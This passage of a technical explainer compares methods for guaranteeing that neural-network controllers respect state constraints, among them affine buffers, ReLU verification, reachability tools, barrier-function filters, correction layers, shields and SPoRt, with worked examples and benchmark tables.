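Even with a perfect simulator, the check can fail because the system is too curved. If a smooth function of one variable has a second derivative of magnitude at most M, its best affine approximation over an interval of length h has an error of at most Mh²/16. The term 2p(1 − p) has M = 4, so ε is 0.25 for p between 0 and 1 and 0.0625 for an interval half as long.

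A smaller buffer width w usually does little to reduce ε, because it shortens only the range of y. The buffer still covers the full range of every other state variable.

The action can also limit how far ε falls. In ẏ = ka, with a motor of unknown strength k, halving the range of k only halves ε, because the range of actions stays the same. If the rate is curved in the action, as the shuttle's lift is in its angle of attack, shrinking the buffer doesn't reduce the part of ε due to that curvature. Defining ε along one affine policy restores the square law, because the actions then vary only as much as the states do.

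To see how curvature can overwhelm a motor, take a load that slides along a rotating arm, about 1 metre from the axis. Its outward speed y has a limit. Rotation at ω radians per second throws the load outwards, so

ẏ = ω² + a

and the motor can pull inwards at up to 2 metres per second squared. If the buffer covers rotation rates between −W and W, the best affine approximation of ω² is the constant W²/2, with ε = W²/2. At the corners ω² = W², so the repulsion condition requires W² + a ≤ −W², which is an inward pull of 2W². A pull of W² would be enough in reality.

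| W (rad/s) | ε | Pull required by the check | Pull required if the check uses two halves | Pull needed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 2.45 | 1.96 |

With a motor limit of 2, the check passes only up to W = 1, although the motor could hold the load up to W = 1.41. Certifying the policy with the linear program's inequality, ℓ ≤ −ε, would remove the excess here, because the true rates at the corners exceed ℓ by ε.

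### Splitting the buffer

The fourth column of the table comes from dividing the buffer at ω = 0 and checking each half with its own ε and corners. This requires no change to the network, because a policy that is affine on the whole buffer is also affine on each half. If y cannot rise in either half, it cannot rise when the state moves between them. Each half has ε = W²/8, a quarter of the original value.

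Splitting can also help with the motor of unknown strength. With k between 1 and 3, ε was 1 and no policy could meet the repulsion condition. If the range is split at k = 2, the best approximation of ka for k between 1 and 2 is 1.5a, with ε = 0.5, and ε is also 0.5 for k between 2 and 3. The condition then requires a rate of at most −1 at the corners. The constant action a = −1 meets it, with rates of −1, −2 and −3 at k = 1, 2 and 3.

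But a badly placed cut makes the test harder. In the system ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a, the undivided check requires a push of 0.5. Dividing the buffer at p = 0.5 puts new corners at the peak of the bulge, where the true rate is 0.5 + a. Each half also needs a margin of 0.125, so the policy needs a push of 0.625 there, more than the motor can supply. Dividing the buffer into three equal pieces brings the largest required push back to 0.5.

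The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of every variable divides the buffer of the cart and pole into 16 pieces with 81 different corners, up from 16 corners. A box with ten variables becomes 1,024 pieces with 59,049 corners. If the system is curved in only a few variables, the designer can split only those. Halving only the range of the pole's angle gives the cart and pole 24 corners.

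All this assumes that a single affine policy is safe in every piece. On the robot arm, each piece may need its own affine function. Neighbouring functions would then have to take the same values on the face they share, as they do where two walls meet.

### Checking a policy that is not affine

A designer who knows the coefficients of ℓ could also leave the network nonlinear in the buffer and use a verification program to check whether ℓ(s, μ(s)) exceeds −ε anywhere. For a ReLU policy, the program has to handle different combinations of on and off neurons.

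For example, the program can check whether the two-neuron network that broke the cart's speed limit applies a positive force anywhere between x = 0 and x = 2. The first neuron is on throughout this interval, but the second can be off or on, so the program splits the problem into two cases. The force is 2x − 1 when the second neuron is off (x ≤ 1) and 3 − 2x when it is on (x ≥ 1). Each case is affine, so the program only has to check its endpoints. It finds a force of +1 at x = 1, which the vertex check missed because it only evaluated the force at x = 0 and x = 2.

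With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. POLICE avoids the search by fixing every neuron's state over the buffer, which leaves a single case.

Katz and colleagues reduce the number of cases with a program that extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The program represents the input and output of each ReLU neuron as two separate variables, which can temporarily violate the ReLU formula. It then tries to correct the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only if that fails.

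They tested it on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier dedicated programs had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Among other properties, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Such a proof covers the network's outputs for given inputs but does not establish where the aircraft will fly.

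### Limits on any general method

No algorithm can decide for every ReLU policy whether the closed loop will ever reach a forbidden region, because a piecewise affine system can simulate any computer program.

A number x between 0 and 1 can store a stack of bits in its base-4 digits, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. If x is at least 3/4, the top bit is one, and the affine map 4x − 3 removes it. Otherwise the top bit is zero, and 4x − 1 removes it. The map x/4 + 1/4 adds a zero to the top of the stack, and x/4 + 3/4 adds a one. Two such stacks can serve as a computer's memory, and another state variable can record which instruction comes next. Each instruction is then an affine map that depends on the range the state is in. These ranges have gaps between them, so a ReLU network can compute the whole rule even though it is continuous.

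Asking whether the state ever reaches a given region is then equivalent to asking whether the program ever reaches a given instruction, and Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for all programs. The construction needs unlimited precision and unlimited time. For a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many combinations of affine pieces to check, though their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

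The vertex check does not contradict this result, because it leaves the question open for every policy that fails.

Another way to deal with the limit is to accept a small tolerance. Bouvier and colleagues compare checking many points inside the buffer to the δ-complete procedures of Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), which need the system's equations and a bounded range for every variable. Such a procedure can check whether y can rise in the buffer. It either proves that ẏ > 0 is impossible or reports that ẏ > −δ is possible, where δ is now a tolerance the user chooses. In the second case, y may rise or only come close to rising.

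A simple version of this calculates bounds over small boxes. If p lies between p₁ and p₂, then 2p(1 − p) is at most 2p₂(1 − p₁). For the policy a = −0.52, this bound proves that y falls everywhere once the program has cut the range near p = 0.5 into pieces 1/64 wide. The vertex check certifies the policy a = −0.5 from four corners, but the box method never succeeds for it, because the rate at p = 0.5 is exactly zero and the bound on any piece containing that point stays slightly positive.

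### Reachability tools in 2026

The programs in the competition described by Sasaki and colleagues check the whole closed loop. They start from a set of possible initial states and calculate a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach in the next control period. They repeat this until the end of the test. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the whole test.

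In each period, the verifier must enclose both the network's outputs and the physical system's motion. For the network, CROWN-Reach replaces each nonlinear neuron with straight-line bounds above and below. A ReLU neuron that stays on or stays off over the whole set needs no approximation, so this step would add no error inside a buffer made by POLICE. For the motion, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error bound. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a family of curved sets that are quick to transform.

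The enclosures are slightly too large, and the excess can build up from one period to the next. To limit it, the programs often divide the initial set into smaller boxes and follow each one separately. Some of the results from 2026, all on the same 64-core server, were:

| Test | State variables | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
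| Steering a car to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor altitude | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of state variables. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while CORA finished in 33 seconds. No program solved the docking test, even though it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the test's safety limit, a maximum speed that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The limit involves square roots of sums of squares, so it also doesn't have the form Cs ≤ d that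 the vertex check needs.

In the navigation test, CORA's time fell from almost seven minutes to about two seconds with the second network, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Like POLICE, this method shapes the network during training to make a later proof easier.

A cart and pole was harder to verify. The network updates its output every 0.02 seconds and the test lasts 10 seconds, so the errors can build up over 500 periods. Only CORA verified it, in 227 seconds, and only after its team had shrunk the range of each of the four initial state variables to 40 per cent. The reduced set has less than 3 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

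None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues found almost the same set of solved and unsolved problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster. Its time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability as a current challenge in verifying learned systems, along with building correct and useful abstractions of the environment in reinforcement learning.

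These programs can also prove that a controller is unsafe by finding a counterexample, which a failed vertex check does not provide. In another version of the double pendulum test, CROWN-Reach simulated the pendulum with both angles and both angular speeds at their highest initial values, and the pendulum left the permitted range.

The reachability proofs cover a limited time and a limited set of starting states, while the vertex check has no time limit. But the reachability programs calculate where every state variable goes, so their proofs do not assume that the trajectory stays in S. This calculation requires the equations of motion. For a black-box system, a designer could use a fitted affine model instead, with a bound on the error in each state variable, and treat the error as a disturbance. The bounds would have to hold for every state variable, not only the constrained output, and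 at every state the system might visit, including those outside the buffer.

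## Other ways to guarantee a constraint, and when to prefer them

A designer who has the equations of motion can use them to check a finished policy, as the reachability programs do, or to correct the policy's actions while the system runs. If the actions are corrected, the policy can be any function, because the guarantee depends only on the corrected action.

### Control barrier functions

The usual tool for this is a control barrier function H(s). It is zero or positive at the states that count as safe, and negative at every state that breaks the constraint. At each safe state, some available action must satisfy

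Ḣ ≥ −κH

where κ is a positive constant. If the controller always picks such an action, H can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. For the limit Cs ≤ d, the simplest candidate is H = d − Cs, and the condition becomes ẏ ≤ κ(d − y). This is the slow-approach condition that a designer can also check at the vertices of a buffer. The vertex check proves it in advance for a whole region, while a barrier function enforces it at the current state only.

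Most of this work assumes that the action enters the equations linearly, as a force does in Newton's second law. At any given state, the condition is then a linear inequality g·a ≤ b, and the controller calculates g and b from the equations and the state. A safety filter replaces the policy's output μ(s) with the closest permitted action. In the standard form, set out by Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, the filter solves a quadratic program at every time step:

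minimise ‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to g·a ≤ b and the motors' limits

With one constraint and no motor limits, no solver is necessary. If μ(s) breaks the constraint, the shortest way back to the line g·a = b runs along g. Moving a distance t‖g‖ in that direction lowers g·a by t‖g‖², so t has to equal the excess divided by ‖g‖². This gives the formula that Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use for a single constraint:

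a = μ(s) − g·max(0, g·μ(s) − b)/‖g‖²

Suppose two motors must satisfy a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 1 and the network returns (1, 1). The left side is 3, so the excess is 2. Here g = (1, 2) and ‖g‖² = 5, so the filter subtracts 2/5 of g and returns (0.6, 0.2), which meets the constraint with equality.

The filter is less cautious than an affine policy because it uses the system's equations. In the system ẏ = 2p(1 − p) + a with the limit y ≤ 1 and κ = 2.5, the filter caps the action at 2.5(1 − y) − 2p(1 − p). At y = 0.9 the cap is −0.25 for p = 0.5 and +0.25 for p = 0. The affine policy a = 2 − 2.5y returns −0.25 in both cases, because it always subtracts 0.5, the largest value of 2p(1 − p), from 2.5(1 − y).

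The guarantee holds only if every safe state has a permitted action, which the designer has to prove. With a motor range of ±0.4, for example, no action holds y at the limit when p = 0.5, so 1 − y is not a valid barrier function. The filter would work normally until the system reached that state, where the quadratic program would have no solution.

### Barriers for systems that have to brake

If the limit is on position and the controller commands force, Ḣ does not contain the action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, describe the standard remedy, a high-order barrier function, which builds on the chain of bounds of Xiao and Belta. For relative degree 2 it defines

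ψ = Ḣ + k₁H

and requires ψ̇ + k₂ψ ≥ 0, with positive constants k₁ and k₂. With H = d − y and k₁ = β, the condition ψ ≥ 0 is the speed limit ẏ ≤ β(d − y), the slanted edge of the buffer that Bouvier and colleagues use. The condition on the action becomes

ÿ ≤ −βẏ + k₂(β(d − y) − ẏ)

Setting k₂ = 0 gives the vertex condition without its margin of 2ε. A positive k₂ restricts the control less in states well below the edge. For example, with β = k₂ = 2.5, the 1-kilogram cart may move at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres from the wall. If it is moving at 0.2 metres per second, the barrier condition allows it to accelerate at up to 0.25 metres per second squared, while the condition with k₂ = 0 requires it to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more.

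A barrier function's edge can also be curved, which a polytope's cannot. While the cart moves towards the wall, its 3-newton motor can stop it within ẋ²/6 metres, so a natural choice is

H = d − x − ẋ²/6

Full braking keeps this H constant, so a permitted action always exists. The cart may then travel at 1 metre per second with 17 centimetres left, whereas the straight edge allows about 0.42 metres per second at that distance.

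A disturbance that acts through the motors takes up part of the permitted range. If the designer knows its largest size, the filter can subtract its worst effect on ψ̇, as with the margin δ in the vertex check. Wang and colleagues also cover disturbances with an unknown bound. They use a term such as k/H, which grows without limit near the edge of the safe set, so it exceeds any bounded disturbance before the state reaches the edge. For ẏ = a + u with an unknown disturbance u, the resulting condition includes a push of k/(d − y)², which quadruples each time d − y halves. Their problem statement puts no limits on the actions, but a real motor has limits, and a disturbance stronger than the motor would still carry the state over the edge.

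### Learned barriers

Finding a valid H by hand is often hard, so some methods train a neural network as the barrier function. Training penalises two errors, which are having H ≥ 0 at a state that breaks the constraint and having H ≥ 0 at a state where no permitted action is found. It checks for these errors only at sampled states, so H can be wrong between them, just as an ε estimated from samples can be too low. Until a verification program rules out both errors at every state, the barrier can help training but cannot guarantee the constraint, which is why PPO-Barrier could still break the constraint on the robot arm.

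Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping H fixed and learning only how fast the state may approach the edge. They multiply κH by a factor that a second network computes from the state. Their theorem assumes that H is valid and that a permitted action still exists under the learned factor. They place no limits on the factor, so the designer has to check separately that a permitted action exists. In the example with a motor range of ±0.6, a factor that turned κ into −1 would require a ≤ −0.7 at y = 0.8 and p = 0.5, which the motor cannot supply.

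### Building the constraint into the network

Adding a filter after training can make a policy fail at its task. In a robot navigation experiment in *CAffNet* (2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues added a correction to the outputs of a network trained without one, and the robot got stuck beside an obstacle. If the correction is the network's last layer during training, gradient descent can adjust the other layers to work with it. The layer also keeps actions within the constraint during training, whereas a POLICEd policy may violate the constraint many times before it passes the vertex check.

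HardNet extends the formula for one constraint to several. It measures how far the network's output violates each bound and removes all the violations in one step, using the pseudoinverse of the constraint matrix. This works if the rows of the matrix are linearly independent, so there cannot be more rows than outputs. Each row may have both an upper and a lower bound.

Suppose instead that two motors have three constraints, a₁ ≤ 1, a₂ ≤ 1 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5, and that the network outputs (2, 1.2). HardNet's formula changes this to about (0.83, 0.83), which violates the last constraint because the sum is 1.67.

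CAffNet, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, handles any number of constraints by trying combinations of them:

1. If the network's output meets every constraint, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, take every group of constraints that has at most as many members as there are outputs. For each group, find the closest action that meets its members with equality.
3. Discard the candidates that break any other constraint.
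4. Return the remaining candidate closest to the original output.

In the example, the three single constraints give (1, 1.2), (2, 1) and (1.15, 0.35), each of which breaks another constraint. The pairs give three more points. Of these, (1, 1) breaks the limit on the sum, while (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are permitted. CAffNet returns (1, 0.5), the closer of the two permitted points.

A second network can also move each candidate along the face where its constraints hold with equality, so training can choose a point other than the closest one. When two candidates are equally close, the output can jump between them as the state changes. Zhao and colleagues prove in their paper on safe-by-design controllers that the system stays safe in continuous time despite these jumps. At a jump, the system may follow an average of the actions on either side, and that average meets any linear constraint that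 those actions all meet.

### The unicycle experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot whose controller sets its forward speed and turning rate. The robot had to reach a goal past three obstacles. The network added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller that ignored the obstacles. Its two outputs had to satisfy 13 constraints, which came from barrier functions for the obstacles and limits on the state and commands. They trained each method five times from 300 starting states, with penalties for violations.

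| Method | Average cost | Largest violation | Constraints violated | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 438,000 | 0.1295 | 2.6% | 0.04 s |
| HardNet | 451,000 | 0.1305 | 2.6% | 1.16 s |
| CAffNet | 862,000 | 0 | 0% | 1.56 s |

CAffNet got near the goal without a collision, while the other two methods hit obstacles. Its cost, which mainly measures distance from the goal, was almost twice as high. HardNet's failure is unsurprising because 13 constraints on two outputs violate its assumptions. One caption in the paper attributes these results to a single integrator, a point whose controller sets its velocity directly, but the text describes an experiment with the unicycle.

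The companion paper tests a single integrator. In that test, CAffNet and a faster version of it had the lowest average cost and did not violate the constraints used in training. A quadratic-program filter with a fixed κ had a higher cost and took longer to run.

The faster version, CAffNet-Lite, tries only single constraints and groups of the largest size. This would not reduce the number of candidates for the unicycle, which is 13 + 78 = 91 in both versions. With 13 constraints on seven outputs, it would reduce the number from 5,811 to 1,729. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing combinations. Its output layer finds the closest permitted point by an iterative method and also handles constraints with curved boundaries, as long as the permitted set is convex.

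### A correct action with a wrong model

All these layers guarantee that the action satisfies an inequality, and the inequality protects the state only if the equations behind it are right. Suppose the filter for the example uses the term 2p(1 − p), but the real system has 2.4p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the largest action that the filter permits is 2.5(1 − y) − 0.5, so the real rate can be

ẏ = 2.5(1 − y) + 0.1

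and y settles at 1.04. The action never breaks its constraint, and the state breaks the limit. A table of constraint violations would still show zero. Zhao and colleagues say themselves that their guarantee does not ensure an accurate model, and their simulated robot follows the same equations as the constraints do.

A margin for the model's error repairs this, and it also makes the filter usable without equations. Let ℓ be the affine function that the designer has fitted to measured rates in the buffer, with a valid error bound ε. The filter can then require

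ℓ(s, a) ≤ κ(d − y) − ε

inside the buffer, which implies ẏ ≤ κ(d − y). In the example ℓ = 0.25 + a and ε = 0.25, so the condition is a ≤ 2 − 2.5y. The earlier affine policy always returned exactly this value, whereas the filter treats it as a ceiling and lets the network return any lower value that suits the task.

This fitted filter gives the same kind of guarantee as a POLICEd policy from the same data. It needs no affine network or vertices, and for one constraint it takes one line of arithmetic per step. The POLICEd policy's advantages are that the finished controller is an ordinary network and that the vertex check does not depend on the coefficients of ℓ. Bouvier and colleagues did not include such a filter among their baselines, so there is no measured comparison of the two.

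### Mixing the corners of the safe action set

An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2020), applies the corner argument to actions instead of states. At each time step, the method calculates the polytope of available actions that keep the next state within its limits. The network outputs one positive weight per corner, with the weights adding up to 1, and the action is the weighted average of the corners.

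In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a point at (0.5, 0.5) must stay in the unit square, and the action is added to its position. Neither component of the action can be negative, so the safe actions form a square with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Weighting these corners equally gives the action (0.25, 0.25). After a step of (0.1, 0.1), the square of safe actions shrinks to a side of 0.4, and the controller has to find its corners again. Finding them is hard in general when there are many dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues used hand-made rules for their systems.

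This method checks the constraint only one step ahead, which is not enough for a system that has to brake. In the pendulum test, the pendulum must stay within 1 radian of upright, and the motor can shift its angle at the next time step by at most 0.11 radians. If the pendulum is at 0.95 radians and moving outward at 4 radians per second, it will pass 1 radian at the next step whatever torque the motor applies. The controller then picks the action that comes closest to satisfying the constraint, but cannot guarantee safety. The angle nevertheless stayed within its limits throughout training in this test.

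Li, Li and colleagues (2022) look further ahead in *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*. They start with all the permitted states and remove those from which no action is certain to keep the next state in the set. Repeating this k times leaves states from which the controller can stay within the limits for at least k steps. While the system runs, the governor changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the next state in this set.

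The corner argument also covers uncertain parameters in the model. If a motor's strength lies between 1 and 3 and the next state depends on it linearly, checking strengths 1 and 3 is enough. The method also allows non-convex limits, such as the space around an obstacle, by dividing the space into polytopes.

### Shielding with a backup controller

A shield replaces an unsafe action with the action of a trusted backup controller, rather than adjusting it. It allows the learned action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose the 1-kilogram cart moves at 1 metre per second and the policy returns a full push towards the wall for 0.1 seconds. The cart would advance 11.5 centimetres and reach 1.3 metres per second, from which full braking takes 28 centimetres. The shield therefore allows the push if the wall is 50 centimetres away, but brakes if it is 30 centimetres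 away.

This calculation needs a model of the system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn one from data while the policy trains. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is large where there are few data. The shield predicts one step under the learned policy and the following steps under the backup. It allows the learned policy's action if the predicted states, including their uncertainty, stay within the limits and end in a region where the backup is known to keep the system safe forever.

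The designer must supply the backup controller and that region, which takes considerable prior knowledge of a system assumed to be unknown. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution closely enough.

| Task | Shield: return, safe runs | CPO: return, safe runs | PPO with adaptive penalty: return, safe runs | Proven bound for the shield |
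|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 200, 100% | 200, 100% | 188, 91% | 98% |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% | 90% |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% | 98% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% | 90% |

The shielded policy broke limits early in training because the model was still poor, but by the end it was safe in every run on all ten tasks. The shield has an advantage in this comparison because the other two methods start without a backup controller.

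On the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot's return was 1,000, the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, which means the backup kept it standing still and it never learned to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup and the size of its safe region.

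The proven bounds come from adding up a small permitted risk for each step. The paper gives this risk as 10⁻⁵, but its 98 per cent bound for 200 steps of the cart and pole matches a risk of 10⁻⁴. The published rule for sizing the uncertainty region also makes the region too small when there are several state variables. With four variables and a risk of 10⁻⁴, the region extends 3.7 standard deviations. This is right for one variable, but in four dimensions it covers only about 99.2 per cent of the distribution. Covering 99.99 per cent would take about 4.9 standard deviations, and the shield would then intervene more often.

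### A bound on violations without a model

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, in *SPoRt* (2025), do without any model. They start from a base policy that is mostly safe and limit how far a new policy may depart from it. Both policies choose their actions at random from bell-shaped distributions that depend on the state. If the new policy never makes an action more than r times as likely as the base policy does, then a run of T steps is at most r^T times as likely as before. This also holds for all the failing runs together, so

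P_new ≤ P_base·r^T

where P_base and P_new are the probabilities that a run breaks the constraint. At every step, the program moves the new policy's distribution to the closest one that respects r, which takes a few milliseconds.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy showed, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷, that it fails in at most 0.9 per cent of runs. With r = 1.12, the bound on the new policy's failure rate rises to about 10 per cent, and the robot reached the goal only 2 per cent sooner. At r = 1.25 the bound reaches 100 per cent, so it gives no guarantee. The measured failure rates were much lower than these bounds, and 1,000 test runs supported a bound of about 2.5 per cent over this range of r.

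The exponent T makes the method unsuitable for long runs. Over the pendulum's 1,000 steps, an r of 1.0023 multiplies the bound by ten. Cloete and colleagues kept T low by cutting the number of decisions per second by a factor of ten. The bound also assumes that the starting states and dynamics stay the same as in the 10,000 runs.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What the designer needs | Work at run time | Guarantee | How it fails |
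|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine buffer | Valid ε in the buffer | Ordinary network | No crossing while the state stays in S | ε too low, or state leaves S |
| Filter on a fitted model | Valid ε and the coefficients of ℓ | One formula | Same as the affine buffer | Same as the affine buffer |
| Barrier filter | Equations and a valid H | Quadratic program or formula | State stays where H ≥ 0 | Wrong model, or no permitted action |
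| HardNet, CAffNet | Same as the barrier filter | Correction layer | Action meets its constraints | Same, or too many constraints |
| Learned barrier | Proof that H is valid everywhere | Same as the barrier filter | None before the proof | H wrong between samples |
| Vertex network | Equations | Corners of the safe action set | Next state safe if an action allows it | System too fast to brake |
| Action governor | Piecewise affine model with bounded errors | Optimisation | State stays within limits for k steps | Safe set too hard to compute |
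| Shield | Backup with a safe region, accurate uncertainty | Prediction over several steps | Minimum probability of a safe run | Poor early model, or backup takes over |
| SPoRt | Mostly safe base policy and many runs | Small optimisation | Maximum probability of a violation | Bound useless for long runs |

### A few variables, a simulator and no equations

Suppose the cart and pole are a black box and the angle must stay below 0.2 radians. Without equations, the designer cannot use the reachability programs, an exact barrier filter or a vertex network. A shield would need a backup controller, and its guarantee would be only probabilistic. The remaining options are the affine buffer and a barrier filter built on a fitted model. Both can use the buffer with 12 vertices.

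If the controller's software can run an extra line of arithmetic, the fitted filter is the better choice, because it leaves the network free and corrects actions during training too. With β = k₂ = 10 and an ε of 0.53, it would require

ℓ(s, a) ≤ −10θ̇ + 10(2 − 10θ − θ̇) − 0.53

where ℓ is now the fit to θ̈. At 0.15 radians and an outward speed of 0.2 radians per second, this permits a fitted acceleration of up to 0.47. The POLICEd condition would make the pole decelerate by at least 2 radians per second squared. The 0.53 was an estimate for one policy, however, and the filter needs an ε that holds for every action it may return. If varying the actions makes ε so large that no action passes, a POLICEd policy with its own ε may still succeed. It is also the choice when the finished controller has to be a plain network.

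### A robot with a good model

For an arm with seven joints, known geometry and commands that set the joint speeds, a barrier filter is the natural choice. It also handles the box-shaped obstacle that the single inequality of *POLICEd RL* could not, by requiring only that the largest of the hand's distances beyond the six faces, H₁, …, H₆, is positive. Zhao and colleagues combine such distances for the unicycle's obstacles into one smooth barrier function:

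H = (ln(e^(σH₁) + … + e^(σH_m)) − ln m)/σ

This H never exceeds the largest distance, but it can be up to (ln m)/σ lower. With their σ of 10, a six-sided obstacle grows by up to 18 centimetres, which is far too much for a box a few centimetres wide. A σ of 200 reduces this to 0.9 centimetres. The designer must also add a margin for model error, and more barriers if other parts of the arm could hit the box.

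The choice between a quadratic program and CAffNet depends on the number of constraints. The arm's seven joints have 14 limits on speed and 14 on angle, and the obstacle adds one more constraint, for a total of 29. CAffNet-Lite would then have about 1.6 million candidates. A limit on a joint's angle turns into a cap on its speed, so the designer can keep only the stricter cap in each direction. This leaves 15 constraints and 6,450 candidates. A quadratic-program solver handles either set of constraints without listing combinations, so it is the safer starting point for the arm, while CAffNet suits robots with two or three commands.

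### Many dimensions and camera images

None of these methods gives a hard guarantee about the physical state from camera images alone. The buffer has no short list of vertices in image space, and a barrier filter needs the state as an input. Shields can use a learned model that predicts future images, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that such methods often lack strict guarantees.

The choice therefore depends on whether other sensors measure the constrained quantity. If a camera-guided arm must keep its hand below a certain height, the joint sensors give the height, and a barrier filter can correct the network's action without using the images. The network can then be a transformer or a diffusion policy of any size.

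If the limit concerns something that only the camera can detect, such as a person's hand, the filter is only as reliable as the program that locates it. The designer then has to rely on testing. SPoRt helps only for short tasks with a base policy that is already mostly safe. For longer tasks, it is better to freeze the final policy and test it directly. If 10,000 independent runs produce no violation, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the policy fails in at most 0.03 per cent of runs under the test conditions.
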